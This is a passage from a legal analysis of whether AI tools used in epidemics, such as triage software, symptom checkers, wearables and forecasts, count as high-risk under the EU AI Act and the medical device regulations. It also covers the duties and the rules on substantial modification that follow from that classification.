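Every version meets the second condition, because classes IIa, IIb and III all require a notified body. The program is class IIa or IIb when radiologists use it as a second opinion, and class III when hospitals use its score to allocate intensive care beds. The company's choice of instructions therefore doesn't affect whether the program is a high-risk AI system, but it does affect what the notified body reviews. The notified body must examine the class III version's own documentation, whereas it might examine the class IIa version only if that program is in its sample.

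Suppose a scanner manufacturer buys the program and builds it into its machines. If the program keeps its own medical purpose and remains a separate device, the analysis is the same as before. If it becomes part of the scanner, it is a safety component, because a missed infection can delay treatment. A CT scanner must be assessed by a notified body in any case, because it exposes patients to radiation. The AI is high risk either way. A separate AI feature that puts the scanner on standby between patients would not be high risk, as long as its failure could not delay an urgent scan.

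### Procedure as a stand-in for risk

A university hospital could train the same network on the same scans and use it on similar patients without the system being classed as high-risk, as long as the hospital met the conditions for in-house devices. A missed infection would be just as dangerous there. This supports the objection that Article 6(1) classifies AI systems by the legal procedure for the product rather than by how dangerous the AI is. MDCG acknowledges that in-house AI carries inherent risks and promises further guidance on how health institutions should address them.

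The objection also applies to products that are classified as high risk. An AI safety component in a sterile class I device is high risk because a notified body has to check the device's sterility. If the same device were not sterile, its AI would not be high risk, although it would fail in the same ways.

The best reply is that lawmakers chose the procedures according to risk. The European Commission cites its *Blue Guide*, a handbook on EU product law, according to which the assessment should be proportionate to the product's risk and complexity. Self-assessment is meant for simple products that pose little risk to the public. For medical software, Rule 11 explicitly bases the class on how badly a wrong decision could harm someone. A separate risk assessment for the AI would take time and might contradict the device class. If it did, a company would have to explain to a hospital why its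 program was low risk under one law and high risk under another.

This reply is persuasive about device classes in general but weaker about the AI Act's threshold. Rule 11 uses the severity of harm to separate class IIa from IIb and III. The AI Act sets its threshold below class IIa, and software reaches class IIa merely by informing a decision about diagnosis or treatment. At that threshold, the device class therefore reveals little about harm. A program that helps to diagnose a mild skin rash and one that decides who gets a ventilator both count as high risk.

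The device class also does not reflect the risks that the EU's legislators gave as their reason for regulating AI separately. Rule 11 puts a fixed formula and a neural network in the same class if their errors would have the same consequences. The class does not depend on whether a program works less well for some groups of patients, or on how quickly its accuracy declines when the disease changes. The definition of an AI system covers the network but not the formula, and it applies to neural networks regardless of how well tested or reliable they are.

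Under Article 6(1), the provider of a stand-alone product cannot rebut a high-risk classification by showing that it does not match the product's actual risk. For the uses in Annex III, Osborne Clarke explains, a provider can sometimes rebut the classification by showing that the system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

Some duties vary with risk. MDCG notes that human oversight must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context, and that monitoring after sale must be proportionate to its risks. The makers of the rash program and the ventilator program would have to address the same requirements, but the rash program's maker could satisfy some of them with less work.

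The EU could also correct which medical AI counts as high risk without amending the AI Act. If it amended Rule 11 so that diagnostic software that could cause only minor harm fell into class I, the AI in that software would stop being high risk under Article 6(1) as soon as the change took effect. The Commission's proposal to revise Rule 11 would therefore also affect high-risk classification under the AI Act.

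## Uses that are high risk whatever the device class

Article 6(2) of the AI Act classifies AI systems for the uses listed in Annex III as high risk, whether or not they are medical devices. Some diagnostic software could therefore still be high risk even if the EU moved it into class I. Annex III covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement, but not medicine. The uses that matter most in an outbreak fall under essential services and biometrics.

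The list is exhaustive. The Commission can add a use only if it falls within the eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk label simply by leaving the final decision to a person. In its draft guidelines, the Commission reasons that human involvement does not change what a system is for. This is stricter than the approach to device classes, where a doctor's independent judgement can sometimes put a program in a lower class.

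### Emergency calls and triage

Point 5(d) of Annex III covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches first responders such as ambulance crews, or sets priorities for dispatching them. It also mentions "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", but the wording is garbled and seems to refer to AI for dispatching triage systems. The European Commission repeats this odd reading in its list of covered types, although its examples more sensibly include AI that prioritises patients in an emergency department.

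An AI system that only assists emergency call-takers can still be high risk. The European Commission includes a system that listens to a call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency, and one that picks out urgent calls waiting in a queue, even though a person still decides what to do in both cases. An ambulance service might want both systems in an epidemic, when many people call with breathing trouble. The Commission excludes software that transcribes a poor-quality call and identifies keywords, reasoning that it doesn't evaluate the call. The distinction is narrow, since the system that alerts the call-taker also works by listening for keywords.

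Some symptom checkers may also fall under point 5(d). The European Commission says this point covers a chatbot that judges how urgently people in a mental health crisis need help. This is very similar to a chatbot that an ambulance service uses to decide which callers with a fever need a crew. The Commission excludes appointment scheduling, so the point does not cover a chatbot that only books test appointments.

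In the Commission's triage examples, the system performs no clinical assessment or diagnosis. A system that does either will usually be a medical device and already high risk under Article 6(1). But few useful triage systems would avoid both. MDCG counts even software that reorders a laboratory's queue by urgency as a medical device, and AI that reorders patients is closer to treatment.

Point 5(d) therefore matters most for triage devices that Article 6(1) does not cover, such as those a hospital builds for its own use. According to the European Commission, these triage systems are high risk under Article 6(2). If a university hospital's in-house CT network is not high risk under Article 6(1), it would become high risk if the hospital used it to prioritise patients in its emergency department. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission mentions only triage systems that are not medical devices,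 which would exclude the CT network. Article 6(2) does not contain this restriction.

### Access to healthcare through public authorities

Point 5(a) covers AI that public authorities use, or that others use on their behalf, to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The AI Act does not define "public authority". The European Commission borrows from the case law of the Court of Justice, under which the term covers the state administration at every level and bodies that perform public services with special legal powers. A private hospital group that ranks patients for its own beds would probably fall outside point 5(a). If a health ministry delegated bed allocation across a region to the same group, the group would be acting on the ministry's behalf.

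Eligibility covers how much of a service someone receives and who gets priority. The European Commission gives the example of AI that local authorities use to distribute limited hours of home care. A system can also be high risk without making the decision itself. AI that flags sickness benefit applications for a fraud check is high risk because flagging can delay or prevent payment, even though a case handler investigates the claim.

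An AI tool used for vaccination in an outbreak can easily become high risk because of how its results are used. The European Commission considers AI that only identifies people who need preventive care to be outside point 5(a), as long as nobody uses the results to prioritise or exclude anyone. Point 5(a) does apply, in its view, if the AI also evaluates people's eligibility before inviting them to a screening. When a new vaccine is scarce, a list of the people at greatest risk is likely to be used to decide who is invited first, which would make the system that produced it high risk.

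### Body signals as biometric data

Annex III has three biometric entries, on remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. The last is the easiest to rule out for infection detectors, because the European Commission states that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition.

A health authority enforcing quarantine would be using remote identification if it matched faces on street cameras against a database of people under quarantine orders. The entry excludes identity verification, such as an app that compares a selfie with a stored photograph to confirm that the right person is at home. Data protection law and national law may still forbid either practice, whether or not it is classified as high risk.

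Biometric categorisation could affect far more pandemic tools. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) reports that AI is high risk under this entry if it infers patients' health from their gait or from recordings of the heart's (ECG) or brain's (EEG) electrical activity. The European Commission's draft supports this reading but does not state it explicitly. Its one example of inferring health is a system that analyses patients' gait and sorts them into early or advanced stages of disease. Osborne Clarke combines this example with a separate list of characteristics that can yield biometric data, which includes heartbeats, ECG and EEG.

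Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the AI Act defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike EU data protection law, the Act does not require that the data can identify the person. A categorisation system uses these data to assign people to categories, and it is high risk if it infers a sensitive attribute, such as health.

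Under these definitions, a watch that uses AI to detect a possible infection from changes in heart rate would probably be high risk. Even if it compares wearers only with their own baseline, it still assigns them to a category, "possibly infected". Showing the result only to the wearer would probably not change the classification, since the European Commission treats that as irrelevant when it discusses a mood-monitoring watch under emotion recognition. The AI Act exempts categorisation that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons, but an infection alert would probably not qualify, because a fitness watch can count steps without one.

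This would close off a common way around the rules. A maker that presents its watch as a wellness product may avoid the device rules, and with them Article 6(1), but the watch would still infer health from biometric data. The maker might also still need a notified body. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble to the amending law that the biometric uses are the only ones in Annex III that currently concern notified bodies.

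The classification of fever cameras is less clear. The European Commission does not list body temperature as a biometric characteristic, although it is plainly physiological. A camera that only displays a temperature does not infer illness, and a fixed alarm at 38 °C is not AI. A camera that uses AI to infer infection from temperature, breathing and facial appearance would be much closer to the gait example. At a border, it might also fall under point 7(b) of Annex III, which covers AI for assessing risks, including health risks, posed by people entering a member state.

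A good argument against reading the entry so broadly is that it would then cover most diagnostic AI. A program that reads CT scans, for example, also uses recorded physical characteristics to sort people into infected and uninfected. If the entry covered such programs, the legislators would have had little reason to tie medical AI to the device classes. A court might therefore limit the entry to systems that sort people for purposes other than their own care. The Commission does not draw that line, since its gait example concerns patients. Makers of infection detectors should therefore assume for now that the entry covers them.

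### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

A provider can exempt an Annex III system that meets any one of four conditions, all of which are meant to cover systems that do not materially influence a decision. Providers assess this themselves, but the European Commission wants them to interpret the conditions narrowly.

A system can be exempt if it performs a narrow procedural task. Software that turns ambulance reports into structured records, sorts them by hospital and removes duplicates would qualify, but not if it also scored the reports or marked some as more useful than others. The European Commission also exempts a display that shows the commander at an emergency site the casualties' locations and body temperatures, as long as it does not evaluate them for triage.

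The exception also allows AI to improve the result of a completed human activity. For example, a nurse might finish a triage assessment and then have a program correct the wording or flag contradictions. If the program proposed a different level of urgency, it would replace the nurse's result, which the exception does not allow.

A system that detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, is exempt if it does not replace or influence the earlier assessments without proper human review. After the first wave of an epidemic, a hospital could use such a system to check whether one triage team had given older patients lower priority than other teams gave to similar patients. The exemption would not cover a system that derived criteria from those decisions and applied them to new patients.

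The remaining exception covers preparatory tasks, such as translating an application or finding the rules that a case handler needs. A recommendation about a particular person goes beyond preparation. The European Commission would exempt AI that summarises medical reports for decisions on healthcare benefits, if the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports. This is generous, because a summary that omits a patient's lung disease could change the decision, and a case handler with hundreds of files may never open the original reports.

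Providers cannot obtain an exemption by splitting a ranking system into harmless-looking modules. If the modules' joint output materially influences decisions about individuals, the European Commission treats them as one system.

None of the exceptions applies if the system profiles people. The AI Act uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including health. A score that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate is therefore profiling. The rule also applies to staff, so the hospital's check on past triage decisions would lose its exemption if it also evaluated the nurses' personal characteristics. As a result, the exceptions can cover software that handles paperwork but hardly any software that assesses patients.

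A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasons before release, including why the system does not profile anyone, and register the system in an EU database. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council kept both duties but removed two items from the information that the provider must register. National authorities can ask for these documented reasons and can penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk duties.

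### When a tool meets both tests

A triage tool can be both an Annex III system and a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body. The Annex III exceptions are then of little use, because they do not affect classification under Article 6(1).

Since July 2026, Article 43(3) has specified that such a tool goes through the conformity assessment in the device rules. A notified body therefore takes part in the assessment. If a system falls only under point 5(a) or 5(d), its provider carries out the assessment without one.

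It is less certain whether both classifications apply in full. Osborne Clarke, writing before the amendment took effect, concluded that both apply to triage devices at the same time, with duties under both frameworks. The European Commission's draft is less definite, and parts of it suggest that Article 6(2) applies only if Article 6(1) does not. The new Article 43(3) supports Osborne Clarke's view because it expressly provides for systems that fall under both.

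The high-risk duties begin in December 2027 for Annex III uses and in August 2028 for regulated products. Neither the amending law nor the Commission's draft contains a rule on which date applies to a system that meets both tests. A maker could argue for August 2028, since its product goes through the device procedure and the legislators allowed more time for regulated products. But the wording points to December 2027, because Article 6(2) begins to apply to triage systems then and makes no exception for medical devices, so a cautious maker would prepare for the earlier date.

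### Ranking patients for ventilators

Suppose a company develops AI software for hospitals that don't have enough ventilators for their patients. The software uses age, oxygen level, breathing rate and existing illnesses to predict each patient's chance of survival with and without a ventilator, and ranks the patients.

In an emergency department, the software is a class III medical device, or at best class IIb, for the same reasons as the CT program that hospitals used to ration intensive care beds. Article 6(1) therefore applies, and so does point 5(d), because ranking emergency patients for treatment is triage. No exception applies, since the software profiles patients and its ranking influences who is treated. The classification stays the same even if a doctor confirms each allocation. The company must go through the MDR procedure with a notified body.

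The regional health authority then asks the company for a version that allocates ventilators to patients in six hospitals. Point 5(a) now also applies, because a public authority is using AI to decide who receives a healthcare service. The European Commission's closest example is the allocation of scarce home-care hours. The software is still a medical device, so the procedure remains the same. If the authority adapts the emergency department version itself, it may take on the provider's duties. Even if the regional system is in service before the high-risk duties begin, the authority and the provider must comply by August 2030.

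If the authority built the system itself and qualified for the in-house exemption from the device rules, Article 6(1) would no longer apply, and the authority could assess its own system under points 5(a) and 5(d). The version that affects the most patients could then receive the least outside scrutiny before use. However, the exemption may not extend to six hospitals, because it does not allow an institution to transfer its device to another legal entity.

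The authority could also allocate ventilators without ranking patients. Its software might predict how many each hospital will need next week and recommend where to send them. The software would not evaluate anyone's eligibility, triage patients or dispatch first responders, so neither point 5(a) nor point 5(d) would apply. On MDCG's reading, it would not be a medical device either. But if the prediction is wrong, a patient may die because the nearest hospital received too few ventilators.

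## Does almost every pandemic tool end up high risk?

Software that only decides how many ventilators each hospital receives can stay outside the high-risk class, but much of the literature on medical AI suggests that few healthcare tools can. *FUTURE-AI* (2023), an international guideline on trustworthy AI in healthcare, makes the broadest claim, that the AI Act "classifies all AI tools in healthcare as high risk". According to HealthAI's *Translating the EU AI Act into Action* (2026), most healthcare applications are high-risk because they combine concerns about patient safety, fundamental rights, sensitive data and product safety. Vardas, Marketou and Vardas (2025), in *Medicine, healthcare and the AI act*, describe medical devices as "generally classified as high-risk". *From Bench to Bedside*, an article on the governance of healthcare AI, also describes most medical devices as high-risk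 but predicts that the law will leave out wellness apps.

All of these statements concern healthcare in general, and applying them to pandemic tools extends them to products that have little to do with treating anyone, such as software that analyses sewage. The broadest of them is wrong even for hospitals, since a program that drafts discharge letters has no medical purpose and normally meets neither test in Article 6. The European Commission's draft guidelines state that the AI Act makes no regulated product high risk automatically. HealthAI's explanation is also imprecise. A medical device is classed as high risk because a notified body must assess it, although concern for sensitive data and fundamental rights helped to motivate the law.

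The claim is easier to defend if it is limited to medical devices. In Eglovitch's article, the lawyer Nils Lölfing puts the high-risk boundary at roughly class IIa and above under the MDR, plus most in vitro diagnostics. His estimate applies only to pandemic tools that are medical devices.

### Nine designs compared

The table assumes that a company sells each tool for the use described and, except for the contact-tracing app, that the tool uses AI.

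| Tool | Usual design | High risk under the AI Act? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom checker for the public | Chatbot asks about symptoms and advises whether to seek care | Yes | Class IIa or higher under the MDR |
| Cough-audio detector | Estimates the chance of infection from a recording | Yes | Class IIa or higher under the MDR |
| Deterioration score | Predicts whether a patient will need intensive care | Yes | Class IIa or higher under the MDR |
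| Wearable early-warning tool | Flags a possible infection from heart rate and skin temperature | Yes with a medical claim, probably without one | Class IIa or higher, or biometric categorisation |
| Software reading rapid tests | Reports a result from a photograph of the strip | Yes | Class B, C or D under the IVDR |
| Language-model assistant for clinicians | Drafts notes, or suggests diagnoses and treatments | No for notes, yes for suggestions about a patient | Whether it has a medical purpose |
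| Contact-tracing app | Warns users who were near an infected person | Usually no | Often no AI, and an unclear medical purpose |
| Wastewater or case forecasting | Predicts infections in an area | No | No individual patient |
| Bed-capacity planning | Predicts admissions and free beds | No | No individual patient |

The symptom checker, cough detector, deterioration score and test reader each use one person's data to assess that person's health. Under the device rules, their output counts as information for diagnosis or treatment, or as a test result, so a notified body must assess the product. How dangerous the disease is affects only which of the higher risk classes the product falls into.

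Khan and Saeed consider a language-model assistant that assesses patients' symptoms and ranks their urgency, and they place it in class IIb. Vardas and colleagues list chatbots among the limited-risk systems, which only have to disclose that they are machines. That is correct for a chatbot that gives a test centre's opening hours, but not for one that tells a user with a fever whether to call an ambulance.

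The wearable's classification is less certain if its manufacturer makes no medical claim, because it then depends on the broad reading of the biometric entry in Annex III.

A language-model assistant for clinicians can fall inside or outside the high-risk class, and one product may have functions of both kinds. Drafting a referral letter from a doctor's dictation is administrative work, while proposing a drug for a particular patient is decision support. Summaries of patient records are harder to classify. Haimovich and Fazel (2026), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, warn that a fluent summary may omit an allergy or an earlier treatment that failed. They also review a trial with 238 physicians in which AI programs that draft notes from consultations occasionally made clinically significant errors. A documentation tool can therefore harm a patient even though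 it is outside the high-risk class. If the maker advertises summaries that select the information relevant to choosing a treatment, a notified body would have good reason to call the product a medical device.

MDCG's guidance does not settle whether contact-tracing apps that use AI have a medical purpose. An app that estimates the user's own chance of infection seems to predict disease, which is a medical purpose, and Rule 11 would then put it in class IIa or higher. If the app only reports that a contact took place, its main purpose is arguably to protect the people whom the user might infect. In either case, the system would probably fall under point 5(a) of Annex III if an authority used the AI's estimates to decide who could have a scarce test.

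Forecasts have no individual patient, so on MDCG's reading they are not medical devices. They could still fall under point 5(d), on emergency services, if they direct ambulance crews. The European Commission gives no epidemic example, but its fire and flood examples show what the point covers. The Commission excludes systems that forecast disasters in general, including those that scan social media for new topics. A system that helps commanders position firefighters in advance falls under point 5(d), but the Commission exempts it as preparatory if analysts and the commander confirm the assessment. A system that predicts how a wildfire will spread and then dispatches crews, or clearly recommends how to allocate them, is high risk. By analogy, a wastewater forecast would not be high risk under this point unless its maker connected it to ambulance dispatch.

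According to the European Commission, point 5(d) does not cover AI that estimates healing times for managing rooms and beds. This exempts more than it seems to, because a healing time is a prediction about one patient. The Commission considers only Annex III and does not say whether such software is a medical device. Estimates used only to plan cleaning and staffing serve the hospital, but if the maker recommends them for deciding who can go home, they inform the patient's care and Rule 11 applies. Haimovich and Fazel make a similar distinction for operating theatres, where they want much stronger evidence for autonomous scheduling that can alter access to treatment than for a dashboard that estimates how long an operation will take.

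An AI medical device for a pandemic can also avoid the high-risk label by being in class I, but examples are hard to find. One might be a version of MDCG's symbols-to-speech software that used AI to predict the next word for patients on ventilators. Osborne Clarke suggests that makers of class I software cannot rely on self-certification to avoid the label, but that is hard to reconcile with Article 6(1) and MDCG's table.

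### Which design changes alter the label

Adding a human reviewer seldom keeps a tool from being classified as high risk. Independent review can lower a medical device's class, as it may for the CT reader that gives a second opinion, but diagnostic software goes no lower than class IIa, which still makes it high risk. For Annex III uses, the European Commission considers human involvement only as evidence that one of the exceptions in Article 6(3) applies, and a button for approving the program's ranking would not be enough to show that.

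The phrase "for information only" helps even less, because it describes the very function that puts software in class IIa under Rule 11.

Khan and Saeed discuss a broader disclaimer, in which the maker calls its software merely advisory and denies that it has a medical purpose. In *SNITEM and Philips France* (C-329/16), the Court of Justice confirmed that software can be a medical device if it uses a patient's data to identify contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses, and it treated intended purpose as decisive. Under what Khan and Saeed call a formalist reading, the maker's description therefore determines whether the software is a medical device. They prefer a functional reading, which also considers the software's foreseeable influence on decisions about individual patients, because clinicians often rely on scores and alerts even when they formally remain in charge.

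The functional reading would catch more evasive labels, but it fits less well with a definition of intended purpose based on what the maker states. The dispute is less important for most pandemic tools, because a company that wants to sell an infection detector has to tell buyers somewhere that it detects infections.

Removing the diagnostic claim can keep an app outside the device rules if the maker also removes every other medical claim. The MDR lists prediction and monitoring of disease as medical purposes, which covers an app that "estimates your risk of infection" or "tracks your recovery". An app that only counts the user's coughs at night, and draws no conclusion from the number, has a better chance of staying outside the rules.

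Osborne Clarke's *Low-risk AI bears high stakes for digital health in new EU regulation*, which predates the draft guidelines, lists symptom trackers, sleep trackers and stress monitors without a medical purpose as examples of AI that can fall outside the high-risk class. The stress monitor example is hard to reconcile with the firm's 2026 reading of the biometric entry, under which AI that infers health from heartbeats is high risk. That reading does not affect a diary in which users type their symptoms, because typed answers are not biometric data. Dropping the medical claim therefore helps makers of questionnaires more than makers of watches, but neither can then tell users whether they are likely to be ill.

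Reporting risk for areas instead of individuals does change the classification, because the output matters here more than the input. A forecast can draw on thousands of patient records and still describe only a district. But area scores can also be used to evaluate individuals. A health authority might give each applicant for a scarce antiviral drug the risk score of their district and treat those with the highest scores first. It would then be evaluating people by their address, and if the software's maker intended this use, point 5(a) would probably apply.

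Splitting a product into modules helps only the modules that play no part in decisions about patients. Suppose a company sells a platform with a regional forecast, a dashboard of free beds and a tool that ranks patients for treatment. Under MDCG's guidance, the company can treat the ranking tool alone as a medical device and keep the forecast and dashboard outside the device rules. For Annex III, the European Commission likewise excludes functions that are "genuinely separable" and do not contribute to a high-risk purpose. But modules that jointly shape a decision about a person count as one system, even if they are separate AI agents. If the ranking tool became stricter whenever the forecast predicted a new wave, the forecast would be part of the high-risk system.

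Osborne Clarke reads the draft more strictly and concludes that one module with an Annex III use makes the entire system high risk. The draft supports this for modules that work together, but the firm's summary leaves out the exception for separable ones.

Replacing the AI with fixed rules removes the high-risk label, but the product remains a medical device in the same class, and a notified body must still assess it. Patients don't benefit from the change if a points-based score predicts deterioration less accurately than the neural network it replaced.

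### Device classes on the market

Figures on existing products support the narrower claim. FoxxeLabs' *EU Commission Releases Healthcare AI Study as August 2026 Compliance Deadline Looms* reports that about 75% of commercial AI medical devices are for radiology, and that all but one are in class IIa or higher under the MDR. These figures are a rough indication at best, because the article gives no sample size or survey date and does not make clear whether "all but one" refers to the radiology products or to all AI devices.

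The pattern is still what we would expect under Rule 11, because most radiology programs analyse images to help with a diagnosis. It also fits with Ratkevičiūtė and Aliukonis, who expect most AI devices to be in class IIa. Counts made under the old directive would be a poor guide, because it let makers place many decision-support programs in class I.

A large part of the field consists of tools that are not medical devices, so even a precise count of CE-marked devices could not show that almost every pandemic tool is high risk. An EU call for research on AI in pandemics, published on the research database CORDIS, lists examples from Covid-19: forecasting, surveillance, the development of medical interventions, diagnosis, prognosis and monitoring whether people follow public health recommendations. Only diagnosis and prognosis clearly involve the care of an individual. Monitoring could fall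 under Annex III if cameras identified individuals, but a program that only counts passengers wearing masks would not.

*Leveraging AI for infectious disease modelling and public health decision making*, a report on a World Health Organization forum, focuses even more on populations. Its examples include genomic surveillance, models that combine epidemic equations with machine learning, and simulations for allocating resources. Such tools would normally fall outside the high-risk class unless their maker gave them a role in decisions about particular people.

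The claim is therefore nearly right for AI that informs an individual's care. Such a product will almost always remain high risk even if its maker changes the disease, the device class, the wording or the degree of human review. The claim is mostly wrong for AI that describes populations. The difference arises because the device rules centre on patients and Annex III covers only a few specific public decisions. It does not reflect potential harm, since a poor forecast can leave a whole region short of oxygen.

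### How a population tool becomes a patient tool

A tool's place in this division can change during an outbreak. In the first weeks, authorities have few test results and little to offer individual patients, so they ask where the disease is spreading and how many beds they will need. Once tests, vaccines and drugs arrive in limited quantities, authorities have to decide who should receive them. By then the forecasting software is running and has access to data, and staff know how to use it, so extending it to these decisions is quicker than buying another product.

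*Predicting pandemics, predicting people*, a paper on the ethics of AI in public health surveillance, describes the same expansion from predicting a disease's spread through a population to predicting individuals' behaviour, vulnerability or health. It lists mission creep, the gradual extension of a system beyond its original purpose, among the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that forecasts infections from a city's wastewater. The software is not high risk. The city then installs samplers at its care homes, and the software predicts which homes will have an outbreak. Each home has perhaps forty residents, but the software is still not high risk because its output concerns the whole home, and managers respond by testing everyone. The company then adds residents' ages, illnesses and recent temperatures so that the software can show who is probably infected. That update makes it a medical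 device in class IIa or higher, and its AI meets the high-risk test. If the city also uses the list of probable infections to decide who receives an antiviral first, point 5(a) applies as well.

Someone other than the company may make the change. The European Commission explains that, under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who changes an AI system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high risk can take on the provider's duties. If the city's own analysts had linked the forecast to residents' records, the city could have become the provider, even though it had only bought a wastewater tool.

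Classification is less clear when a user puts unchanged software to a new use. For example, a doctor might see that one care home has a high forecast and send its residents to hospital sooner than other patients with the same symptoms. The forecast now influences individual care, but the company's stated purpose, which is the starting point for classification, is the same. The draft guidelines do not specify whether a new use alone counts as modifying the intended purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which are meant to explain in more detail when a user becomes a provider.

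## What the high-risk duties require of software that changes quickly

The company that turned its wastewater forecast into a list of probably infected care-home residents would have to meet the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 of the AI Act once they apply. Many of these duties extend work that the device rules already require. MDCG urges makers to add the AI tests and documents to their existing procedures, as Article 8(2) allows. Several duties are hard to meet in the first months of an outbreak because they depend on data and experience that nobody has yet.

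### The duties in the first months

Article 10, on data, adds the most to the device rules, which already require robust clinical data, representative of the intended use, to show that the finished product works. Article 10 also covers the data used to develop the model. Training data, validation data (used to tune the model) and testing data (used to check the finished version independently) must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The maker must also look for biases in the data and correct them.

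Early in an outbreak, most scans come from patients ill enough to be in hospital, so a model trained on them may learn to recognise severe disease and miss mild infections. The maker can reduce the problem by narrowing the intended purpose, for instance to adults already in hospital, because Article 10 requires the data to suit that purpose. But a maker that starts with a narrower version will want to extend it sooner.

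Checking for bias may require sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity. Article 4a, which replaced Article 10's rules on this in July 2026, lets makers process such data if synthetic or anonymised data would not do. Under the text that the European Parliament and Council adopted, the maker may not pass the data to others and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. Two small companies that each lack data on some groups of patients therefore cannot rely on Article 4a to pool their records.

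Like the device rules, Article 9 of the AI Act requires a risk management system that runs for the product's whole life. The system must also cover risks to fundamental rights, and makers must test the product against metrics and probability thresholds that they set beforehand. For a new disease, a maker therefore has to choose a tolerable rate of missed infections before anyone knows how often the infection kills.

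Error rates are just as hard to establish. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 13 requires instructions that help users interpret the output and understand its limits. The device rules also require evidence of performance. But to count a program's errors, the maker must know who was infected, and early swab tests may be unreliable. If the swab misses an infection that the CT program detects, the maker will count a correct result as an error.

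Even accurate error rates can mislead users when the share of patients who are infected changes. Suppose a program detects 90% of infections and correctly clears 90% of uninfected patients. If 500 of 1,000 patients are infected, it raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones. If only 50 are infected, it raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. The share of alarms that are false rises from one in ten to about two in three, although the program's error rates are unchanged.

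Article 15 adds a cybersecurity duty to protect against attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data. The July amendment lets makers of some digital products meet this duty by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of such products. Makers of medical devices cannot use this route because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes those devices, as MDCG notes.

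Article 14 specifically requires human oversight, whereas the device rules set more general requirements for safe design and attention to user error. MDCG warns that a stop button could endanger the patient if someone used it to interrupt a highly autonomous surgical system at a critical moment. In an outbreak, the weak point is the person overseeing the software, because hospitals move staff to wards they do not know and even experienced radiologists have seen too few cases of the new disease to recognise a wrong answer.

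Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life. The device rules require products to be traced through the supply chain, and these logs add a record of how the software behaved. Khan and Saeed recommend recording the model version, inputs, outputs, times and any override by the user. Recording the version is especially useful for fast-changing software, because a maker that releases three versions in two months needs to know which one produced a given result. Logs do not show whether a result was right, so someone has to compare it with what later happened to the patient, and a crowded hospital may not have the staff to do this.

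Article 11 adds the model's data, design choices and test results to the device's technical documentation. Article 17 adds AI procedures, such as data management, to the maker's quality management system, the written rules by which a company controls design, testing and complaints. Once the duties apply, notified bodies must accept a simplified documentation form from smaller companies, and a company may scale its quality system to its size. An established device maker can extend its existing system, but a university group that trained a promising model in three weeks has to build one, which may take longer than the model did.

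The Commission may narrow some of these duties before they take effect. Under the new Article 2(13), it must specify by 2 August 2027 where it can limit an AI Act duty because product law already gives equivalent protection. It seems unlikely to limit the data duties, which Khan and Saeed count among the most distinctive parts of the AI Act, along with human oversight and logging.

### When a change needs a new assessment

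Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the maker did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if only the current user keeps using the system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a research centre on regulation, explains that the EU's handbook on product law lets makers reuse tests and documents for anything the change does not affect.

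The word "affects" is hard to apply, since almost any retraining changes a model's accuracy for someone. Khan and Saeed would treat retraining as substantial if it alters clinically relevant performance that the maker recorded in its technical documentation, whether the change is an improvement or a decline. CERRE starts from the handbook's rule of thumb, under which a change is substantial if it goes beyond the original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and so calls for new protective measures. CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, because makers might otherwise stop improving their systems.

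CERRE's approach is less burdensome and fits older product law, but the maker has to know whether retraining raised the risk in order to decide whether anyone else should check. (CERRE members Apple and Microsoft were among those that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared.) Khan and Saeed's test depends on something the maker can measure, but it would require a notified body to review many harmless updates. The Commission is preparing guidelines that may settle the matter.

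CERRE also suggests checking periodically whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification. That would suit pandemic software, because after ten weekly adjustments the model may be very different from the one the notified body examined.

Sometimes the maker does not control the change. A symptom checker built on another company's language model may start ranking patients differently when that company retrains the model. Khan and Saeed treat this as a substantial modification of the symptom checker and would return to the last validated version until the reassessment is complete. This works only if the supplier keeps the old version available, so the maker needs a contract that requires it.

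The device rules have their own tests for changes, which depend on the type of certificate. Class III software has a certificate for the product itself, and the notified body must approve any change that could affect the software's safety, performance or conditions of use. Class IIa and most class IIb software has only a certificate for the maker's quality system, and the maker must report planned substantial changes to that system or to the range of devices it covers. Notified bodies must also require makers by contract to report changes to a device's design or intended use, and must check how significant each change is.

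The phrase "significant change" also has a narrower use in the transitional rules for devices that still rely on certificates under the old directives. Such a device loses its transitional status if its design or intended purpose changes significantly. CERRE recommends the official guidance on that test, with its software examples and flowchart, as a model for the AI Act. But Khan and Saeed point out that the guidance covers only these older devices. A change can therefore be substantial under the AI Act without needing prior approval under the device rules, or need that approval without being substantial under the Act.

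### Changes planned in advance

A maker can avoid repeated assessments by planning its changes. Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system that continues to learn after release is not a substantial modification if the maker determined it in advance and the first assessment included it. MDCG adds that such a change is not a change to the certified device under the MDR or IVDR either, so one plan can serve both the AI Act and the applicable device regulation. The plan must specify the changes clearly, state the performance expected at the start and explain how the maker will validate each change.

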